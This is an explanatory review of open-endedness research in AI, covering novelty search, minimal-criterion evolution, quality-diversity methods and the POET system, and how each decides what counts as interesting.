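# Open-endedness in AI and where its criteria of interestingness come from

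## What open-endedness is, and why it needs a way to choose

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing things that are new and worth attention, with no final goal. Biological evolution is the standard example, and *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* adds human technology, science, art and fiction. The subject first developed in artificial life, where researchers try to reproduce some of the complexity of living things in simulations, robots and chemical systems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study it too, because they want to build open-ended programs. An artifact is anything an open-ended system produces, such as an image, a way of walking, a task, a theorem or an idea for an experiment.

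### Processes that keep going

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe life on Earth as a single run of a "never-ending algorithm". It began with something like one simple cell, and over several billion years it produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence. It could do this partly because each product changes what can come next. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and they made giraffes possible by providing leaves high above the ground. But the process was not aiming at giraffes when trees appeared, and scoring the first trees by their likeness to a giraffe would have made no sense.

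Biologists can watch a small version of this in the laboratory. Lenski et al. (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, followed populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for 60,000 generations in a constant environment. A power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling, fitted their gains in fitness better than a hyperbolic curve, which flattens towards a ceiling. They concluded that adaptation can continue indefinitely, or at least for a long time, even when the environment stays the same. But bacteria that keep getting slightly better at growing in the same conditions are a long way from a new kind of animal, so the experiment is better evidence that evolution can keep improving organisms than that it can keep producing new kinds of them.

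Human culture seems to have both. Other animals also have cultures, and some of these accumulate. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and grow more complex over time. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) therefore argue that human culture differs in the unlimited scope of what people can vary and pass on. They hypothesize that this comes from how people think. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of making breakfast for the children, a procedure whose steps contain further steps that have to happen in the right order. If animals cannot easily imagine such sequences, their traditions will eventually reach a limit.

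Technology has left unusually good records. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes that examiners assign to classify what is new in each invention. About 77% of the patents have at least two codes. New codes have become much rarer since about 1870, but throughout the period roughly six in ten patents had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had. The system's roughly 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs, as well as larger sets, and inventors have used only a small part of these possible combinations. The record is also filtered, because US law requires an examiner to agree that an invention is novel, non-obvious and useful before it can be patented.

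Some inventions matter later for reasons their makers did not have in mind. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) recounts that engineers used vacuum tubes heavily in radio and radar, and that others used them in code-breaking machines during the Second World War. Open-endedness researchers call such an invention a stepping stone, meaning an artifact that makes a later discovery reachable, whether or not it resembles that discovery. A funder in 1910 who wanted computers and paid only for things that looked like them would have had little reason to support radio.

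### Programs that finish

Most software, by contrast, has a fixed task and a test of success, and it runs until it passes the test or gives up. A route planner, for example, stops once it finds the shortest route. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) uses the term closed-ended intelligence for cases where the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the means of checking an answer are all set in advance. An objective here is a fixed target, with a score that measures how close a candidate comes to it. Much of machine learning works this way, which limits it because a learner that has mastered a finite set of challenges has nothing more to gain from them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this condition as a "learning wall".

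Attempts to get past the wall mostly reuse existing techniques. The oldest is the evolutionary algorithm, which imitates breeding. The program starts with a population of random candidates, such as controllers for a two-legged robot. It tests each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, sometimes mixes two parents, and repeats this with the offspring for many generations. In the ordinary version, "better" means closer to an objective, such as walking as fast as possible.

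In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment, often a simulated one) tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, when it does well. The learning procedure then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent has to divide its time between actions that have already led to reward and untried actions, which might lead to more reward or none.

A curriculum is the order in which a learner is given tasks. Teachers put addition before algebra, and a programmer can order an agent's tasks by hand, moving it to the next one whenever its performance passes some threshold. In an automatic curriculum, a program tracks the agent's results during training and selects tasks of suitable difficulty.

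The most recent ingredient is the foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad body of mostly human-made data. Language models, the most familiar kind, learn from vast collections of text. People often write about what excites and bores them, so a researcher can also use a language model to predict which of two tasks a person would find more interesting. Experiments are needed to test whether these predictions are good.

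An evolutionary algorithm needs a way to decide which candidates reproduce, reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a curriculum needs a way to choose the next task. An objective provides a rule, since the program favours whatever scores best, but it also throws away stepping stones. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a precursor to wings that appears in a search for better walking. It doesn't improve the walker's performance, so the algorithm discards it. Without an objective the precursor might survive, but then something else has to determine what survives.

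### The problem of choice

A system that has no objective and may attempt anything still needs a way to choose its tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which proposes asking a language model what people would find interesting, explains why choosing is hard. A rich environment contains infinitely many possible tasks. Most tasks drawn at random are impossible, or at least far beyond the learner for now, such as picking up a refrigerator for a household robot. Many others are so trivial that practising them teaches the robot nothing. Excluding both kinds still leaves endless tasks that the robot could learn but that nobody would want it to spend time on. The paper gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different configurations, mastering each as a new task instead of learning to cook.

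Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, give two reasons why a system should not try everything and keep whatever turns out well. Doing so would take too much computation, and a model that trains indiscriminately on material it generated itself may deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Many existing measures of interest can only be calculated after training, because they measure how much the learner gained. A system deciding what to do next needs an estimate beforehand. It has to distinguish what it cannot learn, what it has already learned, and what it could still learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count this among the bottlenecks to self-improving AI.

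### New, surprising, learnable, interesting, worthwhile

Researchers have struggled from early on to measure the right thing. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", which were meant to measure how open-ended a simulated world is. Alastair Channon's Geb, one of several artificial worlds full of competing creatures, later met the test's highest standard. Stanley and colleagues were still not satisfied in 2017, because anyone watching such worlds could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, still described creating credibly open-ended artificial systems as an open problem. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) adds that the field has no rigorous definition of open-endedness, although Hughes, Dennis and colleagues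 (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, have proposed a formal one based on novelty and learnability.

Part of the trouble is that people call several different properties "interesting". Whether something has these properties also depends on the observer, which can be a person or a system. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but can't make sense of them, a student of aerospace engineering can learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of the field may find nothing new in them.

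An artifact is *new* if it differs, by some stated measure, from what came before. For an agent that has gathered at most six logs, "gather seven logs" is a new but unsurprising task.

It is *surprising* if the observer could not have predicted it. Static on a television screen is always surprising in this sense, because nobody can predict which dots will light up next. But a viewer learns nothing from it that helps predict the next frame, except that the picture is noise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that an agent rewarded only for its own prediction error will get stuck watching such a screen.

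Artifacts are *learnable* if studying the earlier ones helps a learner to predict or master the later ones. The silverware arrangements meet this definition, because an agent that has practised a hundred of them should find the next one easier, but they aren't worth the agent's time.

Something is *interesting* if a given judge thinks it merits attention or effort next. It may still not be *worthwhile*, which means worth having, for someone in particular, once it is found. Stanley and colleagues remark that a bicycle's gears look like an innovation only if there are hills in the world and people who care about climbing them. In a flat country, a mechanic might be fascinated by gears, spend a month on them, and end up with something that no rider has any use for.

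Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to cover both interest and worth, roughly in the sense of worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel. It is useful to separate the two because interest is judged before the work and worth is judged after it. A judgement of interest is a prediction of worth, and it can be too favourable, as when the mechanic backed something useless, or too unfavourable, as with the funder who passed over radio and would have missed something of great use.

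### Where a criterion can come from

Some criteria refer only to the learner, such as a rule that the agent should practise whatever it has recently been improving at. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) distinguishes these criteria, which depend on the agent and its history, from those that an agent takes from a foundation model. It also notes that earlier work on exploring agents used one or the other without comparing the results with what people select. Many criteria, however, depend partly on human judgement, which can enter in three ways.

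Designers can build in the criteria for what counts as interesting. A programmer who has a search compare robots by gait, for example, has decided in advance that gait matters and colour does not. *TerraLingua* (2026) finds that earlier work with groups of language-model agents also fixed its criteria for interesting behaviour in advance. This is a particular problem for open-endedness, because nobody can fully anticipate how the next artifact will be new. Criteria that refer only to the learner still have this problem to some extent, because someone has to choose the measure of success for judging the learner's improvement.

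People can also apply their judgement live. On the website Picbreeder, visitors picked images they liked and the program bred new ones from them. A live judge sees each artifact and can change their mind. But people get tired, which limited how long earlier experiments with a single user could run.

A model can also learn the criterion from human records, as Zhang and colleagues propose. This avoids the problem of human fatigue, but the model's standard comes from what people once wrote, mostly about other things and for other readers. Herrmann and Schmidhuber require a truly open-ended cycle to run by itself, without people filtering its output and without hand-made curricula. Picbreeder meets that condition only if its visitors count as part of the system.

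A score used as a criterion is also subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. This happens because there are usually easier ways to raise the score than to do what it was meant to track. For example, an agent maximising a novelty score may produce many solutions that differ superficially but are all trivial.

A process can continue without a human standard, at least in nature, since evolution went on for billions of years before there were people to judge it. This does not show that the results of such a process would be worth anything to people. Hughes and colleagues allow for any observer in principle, but treat humans as the pre-eminent observers for AI research because the aim is to make things of value to people. They warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may end up producing obscure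 theorems or useless proteins. It could go on indefinitely producing new results that nobody wants.

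## Novelty search, which rewards whatever is different

Difference is the simplest criterion a program without an objective can use. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It is an evolutionary algorithm that breeds from the candidates whose behaviour is least like anything it has produced before, regardless of how well they perform. On some problems it still reaches the goal far more often than a search that rewards progress towards it.

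### How an objective can mislead

Researchers call an objective deceptive if following it leads the search into dead ends. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when the wearer pulls them apart. The wearer wants to separate the fingers, so pulling looks like progress, but the way out is to push them together first. A program that scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers would never push them together long enough to escape.

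Something similar happens when an evolutionary algorithm is used to design a walking robot and scores each candidate by the distance it covers. The first candidates all fall over, and those that fall furthest forward score best. Their offspring become better at lunging. Another candidate may have begun to swing its legs back and forth, which walking requires, but the algorithm discards it if it topples on the spot. The lunge is a local optimum, meaning that it scores better than any slight variation, although much better solutions exist elsewhere.

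A problem can be deceptive even when the score measures exactly what the researcher wants. If a researcher wants a robot that walks a long way and scores it by how far it gets, the early stages of walking still don't score well. Asking for the wrong thing is a different problem, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with stories of evolving programs that met the letter of a researcher's request in ways nobody had intended.

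Researchers already had ways to reduce deception, such as protecting unusual candidates from competition, pursuing several objectives at once, or dividing a hard task into easier stages. Lehman and Stanley replied that these methods still depend on the objective for direction, and that dividing a task into stages requires knowing the stepping stones in advance. They were also influenced by a controversial view in biology, defended by Stephen Jay Gould and others, that natural selection is not the main reason some organisms became more complex. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they added an example from Picbreeder, whose visitors bred recognisable pictures of cars and faces mostly when they were not trying to.

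### The algorithm

Novelty search compares candidates by what they do, not how they are built. The researcher first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the list of measurements the algorithm uses to compare candidates. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor might be the coordinates of where it stops. Two robots with different controllers then count as the same if they get stuck in the same corner. Lehman and Stanley expected the search to finish in a reasonable time because there are far fewer distinguishable places to stop than possible controllers, which are infinite in number.

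The program also keeps an archive, a record of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. In each round it tests the new candidates, measures their behaviour, and finds the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. A candidate's novelty score, which Lehman and Stanley call sparseness, is its average distance from those neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

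Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist is the distance measure the researcher has chosen. The 2011 experiments used 15 neighbours. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce with small random changes, and any candidate that scores above a threshold enters the archive. The program also checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to stop the search.

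A behaviour's score falls as similar ones accumulate, so the first robot to fall to the left scores much higher than the hundredth. Once the archive contains most of the ways to fall, a robot can only be new by staying on its feet. Lehman and Stanley combined the score with NEAT, which starts from small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

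Lehman and Stanley reject the objection that novelty is simply another objective. They argue that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular place and changes with what the search has already found. The distinction is real, but it leaves open who decides what counts as different.

### Mazes and walking robots

In the 2011 maze experiments, a neural network steered a simulated robot using six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. One version of NEAT favoured robots that finished close to the goal, and another, with otherwise identical settings, favoured robots that finished where few had before. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose parents at random, and gave each method 40 runs in each of two mazes.

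Novelty search and objective-based search both solved the easier maze every time, despite some misleading dead ends. Novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and objective-based search about 56,000. Random selection succeeded in 21 of its 40 runs.

The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to pass through much lower-scoring areas to reach the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs. Objective-based search solved it in 3, which was no better than the 4 solved by choosing parents at random.

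The second task was walking, with 50 runs for each method. The robot was a pair of legs with six movable axes at the hips and knees. Its only input was whether each foot was touching the ground, so it could not sense itself tipping over. It had 15 simulated seconds to travel as far as possible. For novelty search, the descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second, so it could distinguish two robots that reached the same place in different ways.

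The robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those from objective-based search. The best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. The walking result is more impressive than the maze result, because Lehman and Stanley had chosen the mazes for their deceptiveness, whereas walking was already a popular test problem. The novelty results also varied much more from run to run, so a single run could still have produced a poor walker.

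Both tasks limit what a robot can do, and in the hard maze those limits were clearly important to novelty search's success. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. Robots could now wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping place earned a good score without any skill at navigation. Objective-based search did no better, solving the opened maze in 2 of 100 runs.

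In a larger experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved small programs instead of neural networks and gave each method ten runs on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than the alternatives, but every method did worse as the route to the goal became longer. Few mazes with a shortest route of more than 80 steps could be solved reliably by any method. So novelty search can avoid some dead ends, but it isn't guaranteed to reach a distant goal.

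### Who decides what counts as different

Suppose a researcher describes each robot by how far it travels and how high it jumps, in yards. The archive contains a robot that stood still, at (0, 0), and one that travelled one yard and jumped one yard, at (1, 1). There are two new candidates, a runner that travels three yards without jumping and a jumper that leaps two yards straight up. With *k* = 2, each candidate's score is its average distance from the two archived robots.

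| | Runner's distances | Runner's score | Jumper's distances | Jumper's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in yards | 3 and 2.24 | 2.62 | 2 and 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Height in feet | 3 and 3.61 | 3.30 | 6 and 3.16 | 4.58 |

The runner is more novel than the jumper when the researcher records height in yards. Recording height in feet triples that measurement and makes the jumper more novel, although both robots did the same thing as before. The order also reverses with the squared distances that Lehman and Stanley used in their maze experiments. The runner then scores 7 and the jumper 3 with height in yards, but the runner scores 11 and the jumper 23 with height in feet. If the researcher left height out altogether, the jumper would count as a robot that stood still.

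The results of novelty search also depend on how distance is measured. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, tested a search whose possible behaviours all lay along a spiral. Points on neighbouring turns of a spiral are close together in a straight line but far apart along the curve, and switching between these two distances reversed which points counted as more novel. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when it used distance along the curve and mutations were equally likely to move in either direction.

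A large archive could compensate for a poor measure. As the outer turns of the spiral filled up, they became less novel and the search moved back towards the centre. This worked consistently only with more than 1,000 archived behaviours. The archive helped here by sending the search back to places it had already visited, which contradicts the common explanation that an archive prevents such returns.

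Lehman and Stanley acknowledged in 2008 that a measure of novelty, like an objective, "must be fitted to the domain". *Agent Spaces* (2021) goes further and treats novelty search as a family of methods, one for each way of describing behaviour. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) tested how much the description of behaviour matters. Each candidate was a set of points on a large grid, and the task was to move the first point from one corner to the opposite one. The other points were irrelevant to the task. When the description included only the first point, the search needed about 63,000 evaluations on average. With two irrelevant points added, 21 of 70 runs failed even after two million evaluations, and with three added, 29 failed.

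Kistemaker and Whiteson then reduced the number of distinguishable behaviours in two ways. First, they treated each position as the same as its mirror image across the line from start to goal. The two positions were equally promising, so merging them lost nothing useful, and the number of evaluations fell to about 27,000. Folding the grid along the other diagonal instead left the same number of behaviours but made the goal look identical to the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. A smaller space therefore helps only if the descriptor merges behaviours that are similarly promising, and the designer needs to know something about the solution to identify them. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

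The objection is strong, but a descriptor gives the search less guidance than an objective does. The designer of the maze experiment decided that the stopping place mattered, but did not tell the program which stopping place was best. As Kistemaker and Whiteson point out, the designer has to know which features affect success, but not how. Choosing a descriptor is still a human judgement about what is worth distinguishing, and the search cannot revise it.

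### Trivial variety in large spaces

A designer might try to avoid this judgement by measuring everything. Lehman and Stanley came close by recording a robot's position 200 times during each run of the hard maze, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze without a significant loss of performance. The researchers suggested that NEAT helped, because its small early networks could not produce the more chaotic routes.

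Kistemaker and Whiteson offered another explanation after comparing a descriptor containing only a robot's final position with one containing eight positions from along its route. In the hard maze, the earlier positions closely predicted the final one, so the extra measurements added little variety, and both descriptors worked about equally well. In the easier maze, the positions were less closely related, and the eight-position descriptor slowed the search. But in a third, star-shaped maze, the eight-position descriptor worked better, which they had not predicted.

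Measuring everything also creates a mathematical problem. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that for many distributions, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equally distant as the number of measurements grows. The novelty score is then of little use for identifying unusual candidates.

Other work suggests that the early successes depended on the small number of behaviours available. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Cuccu and Gomez used a task with a much larger range of possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance. In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviours. Such sampling can be valuable because a program usually cannot pick a behaviour directly and has to discover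 which controller produces it. But if useful behaviours occupy only a tiny part of the space, a uniform sample will include very few of them.

Lehman and Stanley noticed that the search in their own maze can continue indefinitely after a robot reaches the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Each robot has technically mastered a new task, and the network that controls it may be complicated, but a person watching would see only another robot stopping somewhere else. Lehman and Stanley concluded that "functional complexity alone is not interesting".

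### Bringing quality back

Lehman and Stanley's first remedy, proposed in 2010, was minimal criteria novelty search, which sets a candidate's novelty to zero unless the candidate passes a basic test. In the maze without outer walls, for instance, a designer could require robots to finish inside the maze, so that those that wandered off would score zero. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either ordinary novelty search or objective-based search. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that it does so by using knowledge of the task to shrink the space of behaviours. The designer now has to choose the test as well as the descriptor, although some evolving worlds drop the novelty score and keep whatever passes the test.

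A search can also reward novelty and performance together. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated their maze experiment in 2009 with various combinations of the two. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, and combining the two produced more exact ones. This makes sense, because novelty search doesn't reward refining something that already works.

Quality-diversity algorithms use performance only to compare candidates of the same kind. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley extended novelty search by making candidates with similar behaviour compete, and in 2015 Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known method of this type, MAP-Elites. It divides the space of possible descriptors into a grid of cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each one. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the cycle, the program selects parents from the grid,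 alters them, and tests the offspring for behaviour and performance. It then places each offspring in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a candidate that performs worse.

If the descriptor for a two-legged robot records the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, hopping on one leg and running belong in different cells. A slow hopper is kept even if every runner is faster, and only a faster hopper can replace it. This stops useless variants of the same gait from accumulating. It also gives some protection to a gait that might lead to a better one, if the descriptor distinguishes it from gaits that already work well.

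This deals with much of the trivial variety but limits open-endedness. Someone has to supply a descriptor and also a measure of performance, which novelty search had removed. Someone also has to choose the size of the cells, a choice that Salehi and colleagues describe as notoriously difficult. A fixed grid also lists every possible kind of behaviour before the search begins. Once all the reachable cells are full, the program can improve what they contain but cannot discover a kind of behaviour outside the grid.

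### What researchers use now

Current research mostly builds on quality-diversity methods, and the grid with one champion per cell is still a standard design. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* describes small random changes as the typical way to produce offspring, but some newer methods train a second network to estimate which changes will improve performance. *From Admission to Retention* (2026), a paper on predicting which offspring will last in a quality-diversity search, still draws on both MAP-Elites and novelty search. The studies cited in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) apply these methods to robotic grasping, crystal structure prediction and sketching.

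Some recent methods leave the designer fewer decisions to make in advance. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes Dominated Novelty Search, which Ryan Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues published in 2025. The method makes similar candidates compete by adjusting their scores as the search proceeds, so the designer doesn't have to set the outer limits of the space or a fixed distance at which two candidates count as similar. But the designer still needs a descriptor to determine which candidates are similar.

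Researchers have also tried to learn the descriptor from data, as in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2016). The method in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) builds its own space of behaviours during the search. On three tasks where rewards were rare, it performed about as well as existing methods that needed much more prior information. *AutoQD* (2025) continues this work with a method that discovers diverse behaviours automatically.

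With a learned descriptor, the designer doesn't have to name each measurement, but someone still has to choose the data it is learned from. If the data is video of the robot, a change in the lighting may count as a new behaviour. A descriptor learned from the angles of the robot's joints isn't affected by lighting, but it is also the same whether the robot is crossing the room or walking on the spot.

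## Evolution and POET, which keep whatever passes a minimal test

Natural evolution has produced its variety without a behaviour descriptor or an archive. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, whether or not it differs much from its neighbours. Several researchers have tried to copy this with a minimal criterion, a test that a candidate must pass to be kept or to reproduce. The program does not rank the candidates that pass. This work led to POET, a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated robots to cross them.

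### Survival as a pass-or-fail test

Biologists usually explain natural selection by fitness, meaning that organisms better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) starts instead from what all organisms have in common, which is that each has to live long enough to make a rough copy of itself. This is the minimal criterion, and evolution keeps producing new ways to meet it. Oaks and tapeworms, for example, meet it very differently. Organisms that meet it still leave different numbers of offspring, and the more prolific ones spread, so natural selection does rank organisms in a sense. The paper offers the minimal criterion as a second way of looking at evolution, alongside fitness. How interesting an organism is plays no part in either view.

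Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, had already proposed four conditions that they think any open-ended evolving system must meet:

1. Individuals must pass a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. The very first individual has to pass it too, or evolution never starts.
2. New individuals must create new ways of passing the test, as trees did for giraffes.
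3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world. A designer who decided for them would have to foresee opportunities that don't exist yet.
4. The way the system represents bodies and behaviour must leave room for them to grow more complex without limit.

They left out fitness because ranking individuals against each other may discard stepping stones. They left open whether the four conditions are enough on their own.

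To test them, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured pixels. Each creature has a coloured body and one chance to plant itself on a spot whose colours roughly match its own. If it succeeds, its body stays in the world and it eventually has offspring. If it fails, the program removes it. At first only the coloured borders of the world offer good places to plant, but later creatures can plant themselves on top of earlier ones.

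Soros and Stanley then stopped creatures from sensing each other, so planted bodies no longer provided new opportunities. They ran ten worlds with this change and ten without it, for 50,000 reproductions each. In the normal worlds, creatures spread out and new colours filled the space, while the altered worlds did not develop beyond their initial state. The creatures' positions varied about 2.5 times as much in one set of normal worlds as in its altered counterpart, and 3.4 times as much in the other. This is good evidence for the second condition, at least in Chromaria.

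The 2016 experiment tested the first condition by varying how closely a creature had to match the ground. The researchers ran each world for 350,000 reproductions and sorted the creatures into 216 colour groups to measure their variety.

| Match required | Average number of colour groups reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51 | The world changed little |
| 87.5% | 178.5 | Steady change, with more complex bodies |
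| 75% | 216 | The widest range of behaviour, with less order |
| No test | 216 | Chaos at first, until creatures stopped planting |

With no test, the creatures eventually lost the ability to plant, and crashing into walls became common, because planting no longer brought any advantage and only creatures that planted left a visible body behind. Many creatures still passed the strict test, but they were nearly all alike, so a pass-or-fail test can suppress variety even when most candidates pass.

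A minimal criterion therefore can't be too strict or too loose, and in Chromaria the researchers chose how strict to make it. They had also bred the first creatures' bodies, by picking the ones they wanted, before evolution began.

### Mazes and solvers that evolve together

A test that never changes may eventually require nothing new. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017), a population of mazes evolves alongside a population of neural networks that steer an agent through them, and each population serves as the test for the other. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The method uses no behaviour descriptor or archive, but a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them.

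Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) designed Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) to correct two weaknesses they saw in this method. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing encourages it to solve the maze better. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training, so difficulty can rise only by drift.

### How POET works

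POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and an agent. The agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional simulation. The robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. POET counts a course as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with a flat course and a random network as its agent, then repeats the following steps.

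1. At regular intervals, it finds the courses whose agents score at least 200 and makes up to 512 randomly altered copies of them. A copy of the flat course might have low stumps, for example. Each new course starts with a copy of the agent from its parent course.
2. It runs that agent on the new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. A lower score suggests that the course is too hard for now, and a higher one that it is too easy to teach the agent anything.
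3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty. The score is the one from novelty search, except that it compares the numbers describing each course instead of an agent's behaviour.
4. Beginning with the most novel course, it tries out the agents from all the other courses and assigns the best one. It then repeats the 50-to-300 test, because a course may be too easy for an agent trained elsewhere. POET admits only a limited number of new courses at a time, and removes the oldest pairs when the list is full.
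5. It trains every agent on its own course. In each round of training, POET tries 512 slightly different versions of the network and adjusts the original towards those that scored higher.
6. Every so often, it tries each agent on all the other courses, both as it is and after one round of training there. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The 50-to-300 test is a minimal criterion. It makes the courses harder over time because, as agents improve, more courses become too easy and fail the test. But POET also ranks courses by novelty and trains each agent to maximise a fixed score, so it resembles purely pass-or-fail evolution much less than the mazes do.

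Wang and colleagues give an example of why the transfers matter. An agent on the flat course had learned to move forward in a crouch, which was good enough there because it had nothing to step over. At iteration 400, POET made a copy of the course and added small stumps, which made the crouching agent stumble. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this agent back to the flat course, where it developed a faster upright walk and scored 349. The crouching agent, given the same amount of training without any transfer, reached only 309.

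In each of three long runs, POET had nearly 19,000 chances to replace a course's agent with a better one from another course, and about half of these led to a replacement. When Wang and colleagues turned these transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category.

### Direct training and hand-made curricula

To test whether direct practice could replace the rest of POET, the researchers picked five difficult courses that the system had generated and solved, and trained new agents on each one from scratch with the same training method. They made five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. Most of these agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, which earned a few points and avoided the penalty for falling.

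As expected, a curriculum did better than this. The researchers started the agent on flat ground and increased the obstacles in small random steps towards a chosen target course, moving the agent on whenever it scored 200. They made five attempts at each of 18 target courses taken from three POET runs. Each attempt received as much training as POET had spent on that course and the courses it descended from.

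The researchers graded the targets by how many of three features they had: gaps at least 6 units wide, stumps at least 2.4 high, and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard hard version of this walking test are 3, 2 and 1. The curriculum often succeeded on targets with one of these features but failed on those with two or three.

These results show that training directly on a target course can miss skills that a wider search finds by accident. But the comparison favours POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. For an engineer with a particular course in mind, a fairer test would choose the course first and then see which method could solve it. POET can't be directed towards a given course, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching one.

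*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) compared POET with a hand-designed curriculum, using robots whose leg sizes evolved along with their controllers. The curriculum rotated quickly through five courses, four of which grew harder as the robots improved. POET preserved a greater variety of bodies and did better on courses similar to those it had trained on, but the robots from the hand-designed curriculum did better on the hardest unfamiliar courses. Stensby and colleagues note that their POET runs were too short to reach very hard courses. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a self-generated curriculum always beats one that a person designs.

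### Enhanced POET

The original POET could only vary the obstacles on its list, and it used the same list to measure how different two courses were. Applying POET to another kind of problem would have required a new measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the original measure with one that compares courses by how the agents rank on each.

Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on a flat course and on a gentle slope, but in the reverse order on a course with high stumps. The program converts first, second and third place into 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The flat course and the slope then have identical lists, so the distance between them is zero. The list for the course with stumps is reversed, so its distance from the other two is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. In practice, the program uses every agent in the current list and the archive. Before ranking them, it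 raises very low scores to a minimum and lowers very high ones to a maximum, so that differences between agents that all fail, or all succeed easily, don't count.

This removes much of the designer's influence over what counts as different. Stumps can be recorded in yards or feet, or not recorded at all, as long as the stumps affect which agents do well. But the measure still needs a score for each agent, and a person decided that the score should reward walking forward.

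On the original courses, the new measure produced the same diversity and difficulty as the hand-made one, but needed about 82% more computation. The researchers also made transfers stricter by requiring a visiting agent to beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores, both before and after a round of training. In a separate test, this change cut the computation to about 80% of what the original needed.

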